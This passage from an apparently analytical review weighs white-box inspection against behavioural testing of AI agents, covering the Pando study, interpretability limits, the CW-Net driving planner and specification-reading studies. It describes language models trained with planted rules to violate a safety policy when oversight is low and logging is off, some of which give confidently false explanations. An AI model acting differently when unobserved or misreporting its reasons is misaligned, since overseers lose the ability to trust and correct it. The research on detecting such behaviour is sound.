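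The researchers concede that the approach takes a lot of labour, and their examples are all small grid worlds. An analyst would not find a six-digit trigger this way without first suspecting that numbers mattered. The results also depend on how much control the analyst has. In RevengeBench, where models could influence the hidden programs only through an opponent's moves, probing improved the reconstructions only slightly.

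### Ten examples and a look inside

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an analyst with access to the weights does much better than one who sees only behaviour, using language models whose decision rules were known because they had been planted.

They trained 720 versions of a small model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights. Each version makes yes-or-no decisions about cases described by ten named facts, following a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of those facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other scenarios concern buying a car and choosing a film.

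The versions also differ in how they explain their answers. If somebody starts the model's answer with "yes, because", a third of the versions continue with the true reason. Another third were not trained to give explanations, and the ones they produce are mostly empty or made up. The rest confidently give a false rule that uses none of the facts the true rule depends on.

The analyst in these experiments was itself a pair of language models. The first, GPT-5.1, saw a version's decisions on ten random cases and wrote down the rule it thought the version was following. The second applied that rule to 90 other cases. In some runs the analyst also received either the version's own explanations or the results of one white-box tool, always for the same ten cases. The percentages of correct predictions were:

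| What the analyst had besides ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

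Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The gradient method measures how strongly a small change in each fact would shift the model's decision, and RelP is a refinement of it. The last three tools are used to interpret the activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many separate features, the logit lens translates the activations into words, and circuit tracing maps the internal steps that lead to the output.

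When the explanations were true, no tool did as well as asking the model, although RelP improved on the examples alone. When the explanations were false or missing, the two gradient methods added roughly three to five percentage points, and the other three tools gave no reliable benefit. An analyst who relied on false explanations may have done slightly worse than one who had none, but the difference is within the margin of error.

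Zhong and colleagues also measured why the tools differed. Whether a fact was in the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in RelP's scores for facts, but about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens might therefore score "logging" highly in every version of the model, including those whose decisions have nothing to do with logging. Such a score shows an inspector what the model's input is about, but she needs to know what will affect its decisions.

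RelP was much better at showing which facts mattered than its accuracy suggests. It scored 78 out of 100 for the versions without explanation training, compared with 62 for the examples alone, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included facts. But an analyst also needs to know the thresholds and how the conditions fit together. When rules used four facts, every method predicted between 57% and 61% of decisions correctly, hardly better than always guessing the more common answer.

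The value of looking inside also depended on how much behaviour the analyst had seen. With only three examples, RelP's advantage was about ten percentage points where explanations were false or missing, and it shrank as the number of examples grew. Zhong and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Write D for the recorded behaviour, V for the model's explanations, W for the white-box tool's output, X for a new case and Y for the model's decision on it. Then, for the best possible analyst,

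$\text{accuracy}(D,V,W) - \text{accuracy}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$

The quantity I measures how much W reveals about the decision to somebody who already knows the rest. If D covered every possible case, the decision would already be known, so the quantity I would be zero and the tool could not improve predictions. This answers Block's puzzle as far as prediction is concerned. With only ten examples out of an enormous number of possible cases, the tool has plenty of room to help, so the small gains are due to the tools' limitations.

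The results don't show that white-box tools are useless for safety. The models were small and the cases were random. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the analyst choose the cases as a next step, which would probably make modelling from behaviour alone work even better. For a rule that depends on a single fact, an analyst could start from one case and change the ten facts one at a time until the decision changed. But every planted rule gives "yes" for between 40% and 60% of cases, so none contains a rare trigger. White-box access ought to be most valuable for finding rare triggers, and this experiment could not measure that.

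### Explanations from inside are incomplete too

In their survey, Barez and colleagues are sympathetic to white-box research but cautious about what it has achieved. They report that some current tools do not clearly help automated agents investigate other models, even though the agents can use the tools at any time. But they say several tasks require examining a model's internal mechanism, including finding intentions that do not show in its outputs, giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs, and verifying that it lacks some ability, because a test can show only that an ability is present.

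The last point is right about tests, but the survey's own account of white-box tools suggests that they can't verify an absence either. In its hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception, but the mechanism is in the other 70%. The survey recommends stating which part was examined, as a good test report would. Examining more of a model takes a lot of computation. Training one kind of tool for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are much larger. Even after researchers remove a mechanism, another part of the network may take over its function.

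Analysts' findings may have more than one explanation. Researchers trained tiny networks on group operations, which are calculations from abstract algebra such as combining two rotations into a third. In 2023 one team explained the algorithm the networks had learned. The next year another team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. The accounts differed even though the networks did exact mathematics and every weight was open to view. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Méloux and others (2025) on *identifiability*, or whether the evidence picks out a single explanation, and conclude that analysts should treat a mechanistic finding as the best explanation so far.

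This resembles Moore's problem, in which two machines that agree on every test so far may behave differently on a later one, and the tester cannot know which one she has. It is less serious in one respect, because an analyst with the weights has the actual machine. If two explanations of it imply different behaviour on some input, she can run the network on that input and see what it does. But she still lacks a way to find the inputs that matter among all the possible ones, and a readable explanation can help her find them only if it is right about inputs she hasn't run.

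### Which safety questions need the internals

| Question about an agent | What behaviour can settle | What access to the internals adds |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail in conditions like its tests? | An estimate, given enough runs | Little |
| Does one suspected feature drive its choices? | The answer, if testers can change that feature | Little |
| Which of many features matter, when runs are scarce? | Part of the answer | Modest help from gradient methods |
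| Is there a trigger that nobody has guessed? | Nothing conclusive, unless testers can try every input | Sometimes an alarm, no guarantee |
| Will it ever take a particular dangerous action? | "Yes", if a test finds a case | A possible "no", if somebody can prove it |
| What should engineers repair after a crash? | Some causes, by replaying the crash with changes | A way to check the faulty part directly |

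An agent's goals are harder to classify, because many rewards can explain the same choices. If two rewards would never lead to different actions, the difference between them doesn't affect safety. If they would, the ambiguity concerns a suspected feature when someone can name the situation in which the actions differ, and an unguessed trigger when nobody can.

Premise 4 therefore holds for some agents and not for others. For an agent with a small memory and a known set of inputs, people can build a model from behaviour and confirm that it is correct in every situation. For a large network that works in the open world, they can build models that are useful and often accurate, but behaviour can't show that such a model is faithful in situations nobody has tried. At present, white-box tools can't show this either, except where a formal proof is feasible. This limit weakens the demand that every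 agent come with a faithful model before deployment, because nobody can yet supply one for the most capable agents. It also weakens the assurance people can give about those agents by other means.

A single fact about an agent's internals is sometimes more useful than its full set of weights. One such fact is the number of states, which Moore's test requires. Another is the list of inputs that a controller can read. If a controller reads only six coarse measurements and keeps no memory, it can be tested exhaustively. Confirming both conditions requires access to the code, but this is much less work than interpreting a network. However, a car whose controller has no memory has no record of a pedestrian once a van hides her. Giving the controller a memory of just ten readings would turn 64 million situations into about 10⁷⁸ possible histories, far too many to test.

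## Whether people judge agents better with a model to inspect

Premise 5 in the case for inspection is that people can spot a dangerous rule in a readable model. An engineer could do this for car B with one line of algebra, but she knew the physics and had only one short rule to read.

Whether a model helps also depends on the job of the person inspecting it. An engineer looks for faults to repair. An assessor at a vehicle authority approves or refuses the whole agent, including its behaviour in situations that have not come up yet. An operator, such as the safety driver in a test car, has to predict what the agent will do in the next few seconds and take over if that looks dangerous. An investigator starts with a crash and works back to its cause.

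### Named concepts inside a driving planner

The most realistic evidence comes from CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes it as a module that plugs into the middle of a car's existing planner.

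The original planner proposes 146 paths the car could follow. One network turns each path, together with the surrounding traffic, into a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret, and another network scores each list. The car takes the path with the highest score.

CW-Net comes between the lists and the scores. Its *concept classifier* turns each list into a few values with names that a driver would recognise, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new scoring network then ranks the paths using those values. The earlier parts of the planner stay fixed during training, while an algorithm adjusts the two new networks to reduce

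$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{trajectory}})$

The first term penalises concept values that disagree with the labels on recorded scenes. The second penalises choosing a path other than the original planner's.

Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations *causally faithful* because the values on the driver's display also determine the car's path. This faithfulness comes from the design rather than from checking explanations one by one. The team also built a simpler version, in which the original planner drives while a classifier labels its internal numbers. They concede that this version may be less faithful, because the planner doesn't use the labels.

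Strictly, the explanations describe the new planner, not the one it replaced. That matters little if the new planner drives the car, and it drives very much like the old one. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, puts the difference in driving ability at less than 1%. However, it is a little surprising that eight or ten named values can replace everything the original scoring network used. The values are graded, so they may carry information that their names don't convey. An engineer could test this by changing one value by hand and checking whether the car's choice changes as the name suggests.

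The classifier is often wrong about the road. On data held back from training, it detected an average of 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its positive results were correct. It was good at recognising "slow" and almost useless for "bike". The display can still be right about the planner despite these errors. If the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high on an empty road and the planner brakes because of that value, the display shows the correct reason for the braking even though no vehicle is there.

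### The cone and the cyclist

On Motional's test track, a car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display had pointed to a stopped vehicle, which Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating".

In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, so the driver became more cautious. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, later analysis showed that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use that information. The planner was choosing unsafe paths, and a backup braking system was overriding them.

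In the cyclist test, a tester who counted only collisions would have passed the car, although only one of its two layers of protection was working. If the backup misses one cyclist in 10,000, a car whose planner ignores cyclists will hit about one in 10,000 of those in its path. The display helped by giving someone a reason to look, but a list of the planner's inputs should have revealed the same fault with much less work.

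Kenny and colleagues also ran larger studies online. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what an autonomous vehicle would do, and The Rundown adds that the improvement in the 99-person study extended to surprising events. That study used recordings made on public roads while a person was driving, so it is weaker evidence about supervising a planner that is in control.

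The researchers chose an experimental planner partly because it would produce surprises to explain. With a mature planner, the display would help less often, and people might stop looking at it. The team describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, and says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. At 10 metres per second, a driver who reads for two seconds travels 20 metres, which is car A's stopping distance. The display therefore seems more useful for learning when to be careful than for deciding what to do in an emergency, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces crashes.

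These results support inspection, but not methods that use behaviour alone. To build CW-Net, engineers need the planner's network, its training data and concept labels for those data, and they have to alter the planner. A haulage firm or an accident investigator could not do this without the manufacturer. Behavioural testing helped in the cone incident, because removing the cone disproved the driver's theory, but it did not supply a better one.

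### Rules that allow too much

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set people a task closer to the assessor's. They used *signal temporal logic*, a language for stating what an agent must do and when. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a guard who never moves. Someone might write the specification

$F_{[0,30]}(\text{at goal}) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,12]}(\text{distance to guard} > 1)$

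F means "at some step" in the range and G means "at every step". The specification allows the agent to wait for 12 steps, walk right past the guard and arrive on step 25, although many readers will picture an agent that keeps clear of the guard and reaches the goal. A specification is *valid* only if every plan that obeys it succeeds, so this one is invalid.

The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers who work with formal logic. Each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag, together with a specification for one team's plans. They decided whether the specification guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or was impossible to satisfy. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

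Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing. None of the three formats was significantly better than the others. Most answers were correct when a specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They found a similar bias when they reanalysed another team's data on a related logic. An assessor with this bias would tend to approve dangerous agents.

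In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Before calling a specification valid, participants in two of the groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed it. Before calling it invalid, they had to draw a losing route that obeyed it. For one of these groups, a program checked that the routes really did obey the specification. A third group just read the specification and answered. The study had 55 participants, who each judged ten specifications:

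| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%. The differences in accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the figures leave out eight people who gave up. If participants had known some answers and guessed the rest at random, the overall averages would mean they knew about 18% of the answers in the first study and 30% in the second.

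Drawing routes may have failed to help because it encouraged people to focus on the plans they had already thought of. When a specification was invalid, people who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had understood the rule but missed what else it allowed. One participant's better approach was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than experts in logic. In this study, though, accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid, so the bias towards approval may depend on how the researchers set up the task.

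Suppose 10 out of 100 agents are dangerous, and an assessor correctly judges 65% of the dangerous ones and 65% of the safe ones. She would approve about 62 agents, including three or four dangerous ones. This would lower the proportion of dangerous agents in use from 10% to just under 6%, but she would also refuse about 32 safe agents. Inspection of this quality might be reasonable for deciding which agents need more testing, but it would be a poor way to decide which to deploy.

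Both studies used simple games, and many participants were new to the logic. The task was also harder than reading a deterministic policy, which picks one action in each state, because a specification permits many plans. A trained assessor reading a policy might do considerably better, but would still have to think of the starting situations in which the policy fails. This is much the same as thinking of the plans that a specification should have forbidden.

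### Following a description and predicting an agent

Verma and colleagues produced descriptions of an agent's capabilities by questioning it in a Zelda-like game, and people in their user study did better with these than with descriptions of the keyboard controls. One group read about six capabilities, such as defeating the monster, and the other read what each key did. Both groups then answered five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence of capabilities or keystrokes led from the first to the second.

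The researchers recruited 108 people online and analysed the answers of the 84 who passed a simple check. The group with capability descriptions was faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. Part of this advantage probably came from the questions. In the published example, the keystroke group had to trace sequences of about a dozen key presses, while the other group could reason about whole capabilities.

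The capability group also matched each description to a short summary. Everyone got four of the six right, but 16% took the description of picking up the key to mean breaking it. This mistake is harmless in a game, but less so with a robot that handles medicine. The questions covered only what the agent could do, so they did not test whether people could predict what it would choose.

*ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for building readable policies, includes a study that comes closer to testing choice. Its 50 participants see situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and work out which action the tree would take. The researchers measure accuracy and response time over four trials, then ask how much participants trust the tree. This tests whether people can follow the tree. But the tree outperforms the neural policy in the experiments, so the two must sometimes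 act differently, and a participant who predicted every one of the tree's actions correctly could still be wrong about the network's.

Few studies in this field involve people. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers on temporal logic that claimed to produce readable results, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its authors. Ringer and Tokic, who counted leaves to measure how readable their pruned trees were, say that controlled user studies are still needed. Kohler and colleagues explain that such studies take time, need a variety of participants and raise ethical questions. They add that earlier user studies support the common belief that ordinary decision trees are easier to read than linear formulas, oblique trees or neural networks. If so, methods such as ORCAID, which use oblique questions to make trees smaller, may also make them harder to read.

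### Confidence without understanding

An explanation can do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants preferred the English text to the formulas and trees, but the text did not make their answers significantly more accurate. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal logic scored somewhat higher than the others. They were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so their confidence would not help a colleague decide which answers to check.

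Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. They also mention an earlier study in which participants who were made to think before relying on an AI system relied on it more appropriately but gave lower ratings. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might well choose the wrong ones.

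In the cyclist test, by contrast, the display made the driver trust the planner less, and with good reason. A trust score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the agent deserves trust. Suppose people rate both a sound agent and a flawed one at 3 out of 5. An explanation that raises both ratings to 4 has made people more trusting but no better at telling the agents apart. An explanation that raises the sound agent's rating to 3.5 and lowers the flawed agent's to 1.5 has helped people tell them apart, even though the average rating has fallen.

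### What an assessor would need to know

Predicting an agent's next move is close to what an operator does, so CW-Net's results are most relevant to operators. An assessor needs to know whether people who already have good test results approve fewer dangerous agents when they also have a model to read. None of these studies made that comparison.

Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving two groups of assessors the same agents, some with planted flaws, the same test results and the same amount of time. One group would also get a readable model of each agent. The researchers would then count how many flawed agents each group approved and how many sound ones it refused. If assessors approved 40% of flawed agents without a model and 20% with one, researchers would need about 80 judgements of flawed agents in each group to detect the difference four times out of five. They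 would need somewhat more in practice, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

Some of the models in such an experiment should contain mistakes, because models built from behaviour usually do. Assessors would then have to allow for errors that are in the model but not in the agent, like the one in Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree. Participants in these studies never had to do this, because their specifications, trees and capability descriptions were correct by definition or by proof, and CW-Net's display showed values that the planner used.

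However, an assessor may not have to find the dangerous cases unaided. If the model is precise enough, a program can search it for a situation that leads to a collision, as a solver did with the Pong tree. Hurley and colleagues similarly propose using software to generate edge cases for a person to examine. It is much easier to judge whether one particular drive is acceptable than to imagine every drive a rule allows.

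The cone incident is the nearest thing to evidence about investigators. Their job looks easier in one respect, because after a crash they already know which situation matters. But they can also settle too early on an explanation that fits, as the safety driver did in blaming the cone. A readable model may suggest another explanation, but someone has to move the cone to find out which is right.
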